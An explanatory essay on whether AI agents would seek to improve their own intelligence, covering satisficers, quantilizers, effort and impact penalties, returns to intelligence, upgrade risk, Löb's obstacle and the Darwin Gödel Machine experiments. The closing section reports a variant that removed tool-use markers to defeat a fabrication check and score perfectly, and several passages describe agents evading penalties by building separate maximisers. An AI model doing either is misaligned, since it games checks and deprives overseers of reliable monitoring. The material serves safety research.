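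Developers can remove the indifference by adding a rule for choosing among acceptable plans. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an agent that aims for an expected total within a target set and uses performance and safety criteria to choose among the ways of getting there. For the factory, developers could require the AI to prefer the plan that changes its own program least. This would prevent unnecessary upgrades, but not an upgrade the AI needed to reach the target.

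### Would a satisficer make itself a maximiser?

Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that a satisficer able to change itself has an easy way to reach its target. He considers an agent that is content with an expected 9 paperclips, such as a 90% chance of 10. Because a maximiser always picks the plan with the highest expected utility, it yields at least as many expected clips as a satisficer would. Turning itself into a maximiser may therefore be simpler for the agent than working out its own plan. The new maximiser would want clips without limit, and would have all the reasons for self-improvement that Bostrom and Omohundro describe. Armstrong makes an exception for cases in which others would penalise an agent for being a maximiser.

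Some readers objected that a satisficer already expecting 9 clips has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would meet the target, whereas staying a satisficer might not. His reply shows that the agent would accept the change, but an agent that is content either way doesn't "want" it.

Another reader asked why a satisficer below its target couldn't simply make the same decisions as a maximiser, without rewriting itself. A commenter answered with an example set on a game show. A contestant whose target is an expected 9 paperclips tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, since that meets her target, so before the toss she expects only 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9 and expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so she can meet her target only by changing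 her rule before the toss.

She would not need to rewrite herself if she could choose a whole strategy at the start and stick to it. But in this game only the maximiser's strategy meets her target, so she would act like a maximiser anyway. When several strategies meet the target, an agent that can commit in this way can still choose among them as it did before, and might keep to a modest plan.

Another objection is that Armstrong limited the wrong quantity. His satisficer limits the expected number of clips, so it would accept a 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^101 clips, an expected 10. An agent that gives no value to clips beyond the ninth would reject that gamble and would not want to become a maximiser with no limit. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and that the dispute was about words.

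The choice of definition still affects an agent's reasons to improve its cognition. An agent that pursues a capped quantity is like Bostrom's 32-clip agent, and may always have some reason to check again. An agent with a threshold on expected utility can settle for a 90% chance of success and never check, but it can also pick a plan that includes building a maximiser. Forbidding it to change its own program would not prevent this, because it could write a separate maximiser.

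### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a design that relies less on the agent's indifference. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top n%. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10%.

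Because the quantilizer keeps only a tenth of the distribution, it can make any action at most ten times as likely. Taylor shows that its expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the original distribution. Suppose a human manager would start a project to build a vastly smarter scheduling system in 1 case out of 1,000,000. A maximiser would start the project whenever it was the best plan, but a 0.1-quantilizer would start it with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, however good the plan looked. It would be similarly unlikely to hand its work to a maximiser if humans hardly ever did that, but it could still read a manual or update its software, since managers often do.

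How much protection a quantilizer gives depends on the distribution it samples from. If the AI imitates researchers who spend 5% of their time improving AI systems, and those actions have the highest expected utility, a 0.1-quantilizer will improve itself half the time. A distribution that makes every outcome equally likely contains no information about what humans normally do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers that use such a uniform distribution, along with other decision rules.

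Taylor also shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and self-improvement can happen in many small steps. Suppose an upgrade takes three steps and a human would take each one with 10% probability, completing all three only once in 1,000 cases. If each step ranks in the top 10% when the AI reaches it, a 0.1-quantilizer will complete the upgrade every time. Developers also don't know how to train such an agent, which one of the people behind the risk-aversion proposal called an open problem in a reply on Forethought's newsletter.

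### Penalties on effort and impact

Bostrom's 32-clip agent keeps checking because using resources doesn't lower its utility. Developers can change this by subtracting a penalty from the agent's utility for each unit of energy or computation it uses. *Laziness in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that an AI with such a penalty would prefer simple plans, which people may also find easier to understand. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025) includes a similar penalty for planning in an agent's utility and reports a test, but it studies how long an agent plans, not whether it tries to become a better planner.

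An effort penalty can even encourage some kinds of enhancement. Suppose the factory's AI uses 1,000 units of computation for each order and could rewrite its program to use 900. If the rewrite takes 2,000 units, the savings make up for that after 20 orders. Unless the AI has only a few orders left, the penalty gives it a reason to find more efficient algorithms, though not to run more computers.

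If a penalty on effort covers only the AI's own computation, the AI can reduce its effort by building another system to do the thinking. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an instruction to push towards a goal is simpler and more stable than one to push only a little and build nothing that pushes harder. They base this on their reading of past research and do not test it. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, they also argue that companies would not want a lazy AI because it would be less profitable. That is plausible for an AI that gives up early, but companies pay for computation, so they have a reason to penalise wasted computation.

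Impact penalties apply to the changes an agent makes in the world. One version penalizes an action according to how much it alters the agent's ability to achieve a list of other goals. Cognitive enhancement is convergent because a better mind helps with most goals, and this version penalizes it for the same reason. Suppose an upgrade would raise the AI's chance of filling the order from 90% to 95%, and its average chance of achieving the other goals from 40% to 60%. A penalty equal to the full 20-point change outweighs the 5-point gain, so the AI should refuse the upgrade. If the penalty is only a fifth of the change, it comes to 4 points, and the AI should accept.

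A large penalty would also discourage harmless learning, such as reading a manual that helps with many tasks. It would miss an upgrade that helps only with paperclips. If it measured only the AI's own abilities, it would also miss an upgrade that the AI built into a separate system. To prevent this, developers would have to count that system's abilities too, which they can do only if they know it exists.

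## How much additional intelligence adds to success

Greater intelligence may do little to advance an agent's goal, even if that goal is unlimited. An enhancement is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success enough to justify the resources it uses. If returns diminish, so that each upgrade raises the chance by less than the one before, the next upgrade will eventually not be worthwhile, even if success is as valuable as ever.

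### Tasks with a ceiling

A careful player of noughts and crosses can always get at least a draw. Once both players know how to do this, extra intelligence won't help either of them beat the other. A cleverer player might still win more often against careless opponents by guessing which mistakes they tend to make, so the limit on how much intelligence helps depends partly on the opponent.

Chess may be approaching a similar ceiling. In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, a 2026 post on a computer chess forum, Blass claims, without giving data, that doubling a program's speed used to add about 70 Elo points but now adds almost nothing for the best programs. He suggests that programs would gain more in a version of chess without draws, which makes sense if the best programs mostly draw with each other.

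Ceilings also limit parts of AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of a kernel, a small program that does the basic arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50% of the best possible efficiency, no programmer, however brilliant, can more than double that efficiency.

### Limits of prediction

Some events are hard to predict even for an agent that reasons perfectly. In a chaotic system, such as the atmosphere, almost identical starting points soon lead to very different results.

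More intelligence can't improve a forecast when the data lack the information it needs. Suppose someone multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by ten every day and drops whatever appears in front of the decimal point. If the number is 0.31415 today, it will be 0.1415 tomorrow and 0.415 the day after. The rule is simple and involves no chance. But a forecaster who has measured today's number only as 0.314 will know two digits tomorrow, one the day after, and none on the third day. To forecast one more day, they need a measurement ten times as precise. A faster computer or deeper thought won't recover the missing digits.

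Errors in a weather forecast grow more slowly, but they also multiply. Suppose they double every two days. If the forecaster starts with an error e₀ and the forecast is useful until the error reaches E, it stays useful for

2 × log₂(E/e₀) days

| Extra days of useful forecast | How many times more accurate the starting data must be |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,024 |

More computing power improves weather forecasts by allowing more detailed simulations, but the gains are modest. According to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, ten times as much computing improves a three-day temperature forecast by about a third of a degree.

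An agent can sometimes avoid having to predict. If the factory's AI can't forecast the price of wire, it can sign a contract that fixes the price for a year. Thinking of this takes some intelligence, but doing it well takes hardly any more.

### The cost of looking further ahead

When a chess program looks ahead, the number of positions multiplies with every move. If each player always had ten possible moves, there would be 10,000 positions to consider after four moves and 1,000,000 after six. A computer a hundred times as fast would therefore search only two moves further.

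*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* compares chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and finds that a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 points per doubling. Later programs also had better algorithms, which may explain part of the gain, but the team that built Deep Blue had independently estimated about 200 points per tenfold increase.

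Suppose a program starts level with its opponent and uses one unit of computing per game. The usual Elo formula then gives these results.

| Units of computing | Expected score | Gain from the last doubling, in percentage points | Gain per extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – | – |
| 2 | 60.3% | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 69.8% | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 77.9% | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 84.3% | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| 32 | 89.1% | 4.8 | 0.3 |

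If a win is worth 100 and each unit of computing costs 1, the program should stop doubling at 8 units, because the next doubling would cost 8 and add only 6.4.

Measuring these returns in Elo can make them look weaker than they are. Exponentially more computing brings only a steady rise in Elo, but a gain of 242 points makes the odds of winning about four times as good, whatever they were before. A fourfold improvement in the odds for every tenfold increase in computing is a respectable return until the program is winning nearly every game.

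Language models show a similar pattern. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) discusses scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall with more computing power, more data or a larger model. Each tenfold increase in one of these inputs reduces the error by a roughly constant percentage. If that were 20%, halving the error would take about a thousand times as much computing power. But a small improvement in prediction may matter a great deal or hardly at all for a particular task.

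### When something else is the bottleneck

Suppose the factory needs 100 days to launch a new kind of paperclip. The AI spends 30 of them thinking, and the other 70 go on building tools, testing clips and waiting for deliveries. If the AI could think infinitely fast, the launch would still take 70 days, so it would be only 100/70 = 1.43 times as fast. In general, if thinking takes up a share f of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

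1 / (1 − f + f/s)

| Speed of thinking | Project that is 30% thinking | Project that is 90% thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 1.18 times as fast | 1.82 times as fast |
| Ten times as fast | 1.37 | 5.26 |
| Infinitely fast | 1.43 | 10 |

This formula covers only speed. An AI that also thought better might plan its tests well enough to need fewer of them, which would shorten the 70 days too.

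Research fields differ in how much they depend on thinking. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, expects that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescopes. Mathematicians need little besides time to think. He also points out that many laboratories shut down overnight so their researchers can sleep. If equipment were holding those laboratories back, they would keep it running. By this argument, faster thinking would speed up much of science until the instruments became the slow part. People would then invest in better instruments, but building those usually takes longer than rewriting a program.

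#### More code, but few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied the effects of adopting AI coding tools, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

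| What developers produced | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so one is a poor replacement for the other. In the kind of model they use, if both inputs matter equally at the start, even an infinite supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 26%.

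Demirer and colleagues did not assign tools at random, so developers who adopted them may have differed in other ways from those who did not. As a check, they repeated the analysis with coding tools that did not use AI, and the results supported their method. They could judge the quality of software only indirectly, and their data leave out most software that companies write for internal use.

The study is good evidence that improving one skill can do little while another lags behind. It is weaker evidence that intelligence as a whole has low returns, because reviewing code also takes thinking. An AI that reviewed code as well as it wrote it could remove much of this bottleneck, though it might then run into another. In the app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, developers have launched more new apps since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has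 not risen. The data do not show whether the extra apps were poor or users were slow to find them.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish bite first and the ones left are deeper and shrewder. He cites a 2020 study in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, which means its productivity halved about every ten years. Chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies put vastly more people and money into the work. Similarly, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s.

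Chip companies kept increasing their research spending even as the productivity of that research fell, presumably because each improvement was still worth more than it cost. An agent that improves itself may likewise find each upgrade harder than the last and still have good reason to make several.

A smarter researcher might also find ideas that others can't. Thorstad replies that ideas run out because of the nature of the problems, so artificial researchers will face the same decline in productivity. This is plausible, but it leaves open where the decline starts. Better researchers could make many more discoveries before their productivity fell to the level of today's researchers.

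AI agents seem to have the most trouble where people have already taken the easy ideas. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible (reported in The Decoder, 2026). Contestants had made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. Six AI models, working from the contest's record of March 2026 with up to $10,000 of computing, made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think AI is so far taking only the low-hanging fruit.

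### The case for large returns

Yudkowsky uses "intelligence fizzle" for the view that most interesting problems need exponentially more computing for each equal gain, so an AI that tries to improve itself soon makes almost no progress. He thinks human evolution is evidence against this view. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans can do vastly more. Evolution also doesn't seem to have needed ten times as long for each new improvement.

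He also argues from the energy the brain uses, which in humans is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking were nearly useless, evolution would favor saving that energy, and the brain would shrink. Instead, brains grew as they became more efficient, so extra thinking must have been quite useful to the animals that did it over that period.

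This is good evidence that returns can stay high over a long stretch, but it concerns survival and reproduction among early humans. Part of the benefit may have come from outwitting other early humans, and getting better at that need not make every task easier. Yudkowsky also accepts that returns on brain size may have levelled off recently, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do now.

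#### Thresholds

Returns to intelligence can increase before they diminish. Suppose the factory's AI tries to design its own wire-bending machine, a task with ten steps that must all go right.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

For this project, an upgrade from 50% to 60% is almost useless, while one from 80% to 90% adds 24 percentage points to the chance of success. An agent that judges upgrades one at a time might therefore reject the early ones and never reach the valuable ones.

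Yudkowsky gives examples of larger gains from intelligence. Chimpanzees can't learn linear algebra at any speed, and once humans could talk and write, they could build on each other's discoveries. Humans still can't copy their minds or rewrite the way they think, as an AI might, so Yudkowsky doubts the sceptical view that no comparable thresholds lie ahead. He admits that such claims are hard to test against records of past growth.

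Yudkowsky also suggested that an AI able to predict protein structures might develop molecular nanotechnology soon afterwards. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since become very good at predicting them, and no such technology has followed. This does not refute Yudkowsky, who had in mind a much more capable AI that would also design and order the proteins. But it does show that solving one hard intellectual problem may not be enough to make the next kind of action possible.

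#### Competition and high stakes

A small advantage can be decisive when agents compete. One doubling of computing gives the chess program a 60% expected score against a previously equal opponent. If there were no draws and each game were independent, it would win a majority of 11 games about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 games about 98% of the time. If a customer gives a whole contract to the cheapest bidder, a factory that plans slightly better than its rival can win all of it. If both factories make the same upgrade, neither gains an advantage over the other, but each still has a reason to upgrade because falling behind would be worse.

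In 1999, Garry Kasparov played chess over the internet against a team that voted on its moves. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and several strong young players advised them. The team played much better than its best individual members, but Kasparov won. Yudkowsky uses the game to show how inefficiently people combine their thinking. It also suggests that in some contests a large amount of ordinary thinking can't replace a smaller amount of excellent thinking.

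When the stakes are high enough, even small gains are worth pursuing. Yudkowsky notes that an innovation that costs $1 million and improves everything a company does by 1% is a terrible investment for a $10 million company and a great one for a $1 billion company. In the chess example, if a win is worth 1,000 instead of 100, the program should use 64 units of computing instead of 8, even though the returns diminish just as quickly.

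### Does intelligence produce more intelligence?

How much intelligence helps an agent achieve its goal is a separate question from how much it helps the agent become more intelligent. The factory's AI could be excellent at scheduling but bad at writing better scheduling software, or good at making its own code run faster without getting better at choosing suppliers. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help to produce things people value. In their model, narrow capabilities could grow faster and faster while broad ones did not.

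Suppose an AI's first round of self-improvement adds 10 points to some measure of its ability, and every later round adds k times as much as the one before.

- If k is 0.5, the rounds add 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never reaches 20.
- If k is 1, every round adds 10.
- If k is 1.2, ten rounds add about 260 points in all, and each round adds more than the last.

Good's intelligence explosion requires something like the last case. The argument that agents will want to improve themselves requires much less, because the first round of improvement may be well worth doing even when k is 0.5.

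Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion would require rapid growth to continue until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, despite bottlenecks, ideas becoming harder to find, and physical limits such as the heat that chips produce. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He cites Alan Turing, who was somewhat more capable than the average person and helped to invent the computer. Thorstad answers that this is one case from the start of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. This is a strong objection to assuming that growth will continue for long, but it does not show that an AI would gain little from a few upgrades.

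Cunningham and colleagues ask how much AI must speed up AI research for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. They roughly estimate that each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has been about 9% per point, based on how much engineers report that AI helps them. That is below the threshold, but it has been rising.

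In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation a very loose first draft. They list possible bottlenecks, including data, computing power and experiments, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Other models produce different results. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple simulation in which AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes explosive within six years. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than such models imply, because each trip around the feedback loop takes time, and that time would have to shrink rapidly towards zero.

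## Whether an agent can trust its own upgrade

An upgrade that could greatly help an agent may instead fail and leave it worse at its job. If the upgrade changes how the agent reasons, the agent may not notice the failure.

Suppose the AI in charge of the paperclip factory rewrites its scheduling program and tests it on the last ten weeks of orders. The new version beats the old one every time, so the AI adopts it. In December orders triple, the program sends two jobs to the same machine, and production stops. The ten weeks had no such rush, so the test could not have revealed the fault.

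Changes to an agent's own judgement are even harder for it to evaluate. Suppose the AI rewrites the part of itself that reads customers' complaints, and the new version skips any message it cannot interpret. The AI then sees fewer complaints and concludes that the upgrade worked. People also misjudge how much their tools help them, but a person who buys a new tool still judges it with the same mind.

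This may get worse as a system grows. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggests that a more complex system may need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself, so a system that could once analyse itself completely might lose that ability as it improved. This is a conjecture, but it is a reason not to assume that a smarter agent will always judge its next upgrade better.

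### How much risk is worth taking

Suppose an upgrade multiplies the agent's performance by g if it works. With probability q it fails and leaves only a fraction b of the old performance. If the old performance counts as 1, the agent expects (1 − q) × g + q × b after upgrading. This is more than 1 when

q < (g − 1)/(g − b)

| Upgrade, if it works | Highest acceptable risk if failure leaves nothing | If failure leaves half | If failure leaves nine-tenths |
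|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more output | 9% | 17% | 50% |
| 50% more | 33% | 50% | 83% |
| Twice as much | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| Ten times as much | 90% | 95% | 99% |

An agent should take very little risk of total failure for a small gain. But if twice the output is worth exactly twice as much to it, it can accept an even chance of total failure for an upgrade that would more than double its output. An AI that only has to fill one order has much less to gain from an upgrade, so it should accept much less risk.

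The agent also has to estimate q. If the factory's AI thinks the risk is between 1% and 20%, it can't tell whether the risk is below the 9% limit for a 10% improvement.

### Backups and trials

An agent that can go back to its old program risks much less. Suppose the factory has 100 days left, and an upgrade will either add 10% to output or stop production. If it works, the AI gains 10 days' worth of output. If it fails and the AI restores the old program after 10 days, the AI loses 10 days' worth. The upgrade is then worth making if the risk of failure is below 50%, compared with about 9% without a backup. If the AI restores the old program after one day, that limit rises to about 91%.

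A backup helps only if something notices the failure. If the AI catches half of all failures after 10 days and never catches the rest, the average failure loses 55 days' output, and the highest acceptable risk falls to 15%. A faulty AI may also see no reason to restore the old version, so the AI would do better to leave that decision to a simple program it has not changed, which restores the backup whenever output drops below a set level.

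The AI can also try the new program on one of its ten machines for 10 days before using it on the rest. A total failure then loses only one day's worth of output. A success gains 9.1 days' worth instead of 10, because the other nine machines start late. With the trial, the upgrade is worthwhile at any risk of failure up to 90%, as long as faults show up during the trial. The trial will not reveal a problem that arises only in December, or only when all ten machines use the same store of wire.

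### One upgrade after another

Small risks add up over repeated upgrades. If an agent makes 20 upgrades, each with an independent 1% risk of failure, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. For 100 upgrades, it is about 37%. To keep the total risk over 20 upgrades below 1%, the agent would have to cut the risk of each one to about 0.05%.

Whether an 18% risk is too much depends on the goal. Suppose that each upgrade adds 10% to output and that any failure is total and permanent. Twenty successes would multiply output by 6.7, and the chance of 20 successes is 82%. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible can therefore expect 5.5 times its original output and should make all 20 upgrades. An agent that only wants to fill one order, and already has a 90% chance of doing so, should not make them, because they would reduce that chance to 82% at best.

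The risk may also rise over successive upgrades, since an unnoticed fault can make the agent worse at choosing the next one. Yampolskiy compares the errors that build up in self-improving software to mutations in living things.

Tom Everitt and others showed in 2016 that being able to rewrite itself does not harm a perfectly rational agent. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) calculate how much this ability could harm an agent that falls slightly short of perfect rationality. In their model, an agent receives between 0 and 1 units of value at each step and counts each later step for γ times as much as the one before. With γ at 0.95, the most total discounted value it can expect at any time is 1/(1 − γ) = 20 units.

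Consider an agent whose choices can fall short of the best by up to ε. In the worst case, the value it stands to lose by step t, compared with a similar agent that never rewrote itself, is

ε/γ^(t−1)

until there is nothing left to lose. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.95, the loss grows as follows.

| Step | Largest possible loss, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 46 | 0.1 |
| 91 | 1 |
| 136 | 10 |
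| 150 | 20 |

The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. Losing all 20 units 149 steps from now counts as a loss of less than 0.01 today, so an agent that makes errors of up to 0.01 might accept a change that leads to that loss. By then the loss is no longer discounted, so it is the full 20 units. An agent that discounts more heavily could lose everything sooner, by step 67 if γ is 0.9.

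An agent that has slightly wrong beliefs but always makes the best choice by them is safer. Its mistaken beliefs still do harm, but the ability to rewrite itself does not increase that harm, because the agent never accepts a change it expects to make things worse.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would do this badly. They also assume that the agent can change anything about itself at any time and that nobody corrects it. Still, the result shows that almost perfect rationality does not guarantee safe self-modification.

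### Proof before change

An agent could avoid bad upgrades by making only those it can prove are good. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that works this way. It starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. Its designers also give it axioms that describe its hardware, initial code, environment, rewards and the computing resources each operation uses.

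The search program tries possible rewrites of the machine's code, along with possible proofs that they would help. As soon as it proves that switching to a rewrite has higher utility than leaving the code alone, the machine switches. A rewrite can replace any part of the code, including the search program. Leaving the code alone would allow the search to continue, so the proof must also show that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite.

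The factory's AI might well prove that a new program produces the same schedules in half as many operations. It would have much more trouble proving that a new way of answering complaints will please customers, because its axioms would have to describe the customers. If those axioms are wrong, the AI can adopt a bad upgrade even though its proof is valid.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that even with correct axioms, a machine that waits for proof before upgrading will miss infinitely many real improvements. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. To prove that a new program is better, the machine may have to prove that the old one would never have finished some task, and no proof system can establish every true fact of that kind.

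Schmidhuber accepts that a real machine cannot use improvements that it lacks the time or memory to prove useful. He adds that humans cannot do much either if no proof exists. This is not very convincing, since people often adopt useful changes because they seemed to work when tried.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Proof runs into a deeper difficulty when an agent wants to trust a smarter version of itself. Suppose the factory's AI acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, using a formal system called T. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs much faster. It cannot check all the successor's actions in advance, because it would need the successor's speed to work out what they will be. So it tries a general argument:

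1. The successor will act only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

The AI must prove all of this in T, including step 2, which requires proving "if T proves X, then X" for every statement X. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system like T can prove this only for statements it can already prove outright.

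Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, constructed by Gödel's method. Assume that T proves "if T proves X, then X", and let S be the sentence "if T proves S, then X".

1. Suppose that T proves S. Then T proves "if T proves S, then X", because that is what S says.
2. T can also check its own proofs, so it proves "T proves S".
3. Putting these together, T proves X.
4. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves X".
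5. By assumption, T proves "if T proves X, then X". It therefore also proves "if T proves S, then X".
6. That sentence is S. So T really does prove S, and by steps 1 to 3 it proves X.

X can be any statement, so if the AI could prove in T that all of T's proofs are reliable, it could also prove both that its wire never snaps and that it always snaps. Its proofs would then be worthless. AI researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

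The AI could add an axiom to T saying that T is reliable, and use the stronger system to approve a successor that uses plain T. But that successor could approve only a system weaker than T, and the systems would keep getting weaker with each generation. This is a serious drawback for an agent that "tiles" itself. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* uses "tiling" to mean building successors that go on to build similar or better ones.

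#### Trusting a mind one cannot predict

The engineers who built Deep Blue could not predict its moves. If they could, they would have been able to beat Kasparov themselves. But they had good reason to expect it to play well. In their 2015 MIRI report *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent could reason as reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself. The title refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

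*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a dilemma. By Löb's theorem, agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent. Agents that trust their future selves for no reason tend to be consistent, but they may put things off forever. For example, an AI might leave today's maintenance until tomorrow, then do the same every day after that. According to the paper, the available solutions cover only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers.

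Logicians have looked for ways around the obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they describe agents that reason about themselves, and it presents two logics that avoid the inconsistency. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust over a limited period. It argues that self-improving systems lack an accurate internal model of how they process information, make mistakes and respond to changes in themselves.

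The obstacle matters most to an agent that insists on certainty. It doesn't prevent the AI from proving that one sorting routine is faster than another, since that doesn't require trusting everything T proves. It also doesn't stop an agent that is willing to take some risk. By the break-even formula, if an upgrade would double the agent's output, the agent needs only a better than even chance that it will work, even if failure would leave it with no output at all.

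### Testing instead of proving

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They give the example of a coding agent that gets a new tool for testing its work. The tool may help, or it may confuse the agent if it was designed for a different setup, and the easiest way to find out is to try it.

Their system started with one coding agent, a language model that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, it did the following:

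1. It picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions. High scorers were more likely to be picked, especially if they had produced few working descendants, but any agent without a perfect score had a chance.
2. A separate language model read the logs of the agent's failed tasks and suggested an improvement.
3. The agent made the change to its own code.
4. The new agent tried 10 coding tasks. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive, and promising agents went on to harder trials with more tasks.

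The changes affected only the code around the language model, such as its tools and the order in which it worked. The model stayed the same, as did the rules for choosing and testing agents, which the agents could not edit.

The best agent found this way solved 50% of its tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search. Zhang and colleagues also tested weaker versions of their system.

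| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive (last row), a change for the worse became the starting point for everything after it, and the system made almost no progress. The full system could return to any earlier version, and the ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent included two that had scored worse than their parents.

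On SWE-bench, only 51.3% of the new agents could still do basic code editing. A lone agent that changed itself once, with no test and no backup, would have had about a 49% risk of crippling itself. By the break-even formula, a successful change would have needed to nearly double its performance to justify that risk.

### Why the best score is too good

The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks but 30.7% when Zhang and colleagues tested it on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14% on both, so the 50 tasks were not simply easier, and the best agent's gain over the original was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark.

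An agent that picks its best-scoring variant on a noisy test tends to overestimate the improvement. Suppose ten variants can each solve 30% of all possible tasks, and each one tries 50 of them. By luck alone, their scores will typically differ from 30% by 6 or 7 percentage points, and the best of the ten will score about 40% on average. An agent that adopts this variant will think it has gained 10 points when it has gained nothing. Each additional variant slightly raises the likely top score. The changes in the experiment may also have suited those particular tasks, since the suggestions came from logs of attempts at them.

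An agent can correct for this by retesting the winner on tasks that weren't used to choose it. Such tests suggest that much of the improvement was real. The best agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the original agent's 14.2%. But an upgrade can work well in one setting and hardly at all in another. When Zhang and colleagues gave the best Polyglot agent a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 36.8%, compared with 35.6% for the original agent with the same model.

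#### Cheating the test

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the agents from inventing results for tools they had never run. Whenever an agent used a tool, its program put special markers in the log. If the markers turned up in text the model had made up, the researchers knew it was faking tool use.

After only two changes, one variant got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The check then found nothing, and the inventions could continue. The variant cheated even though the researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and such cheating was more common when they left the code visible. Another variant scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating.

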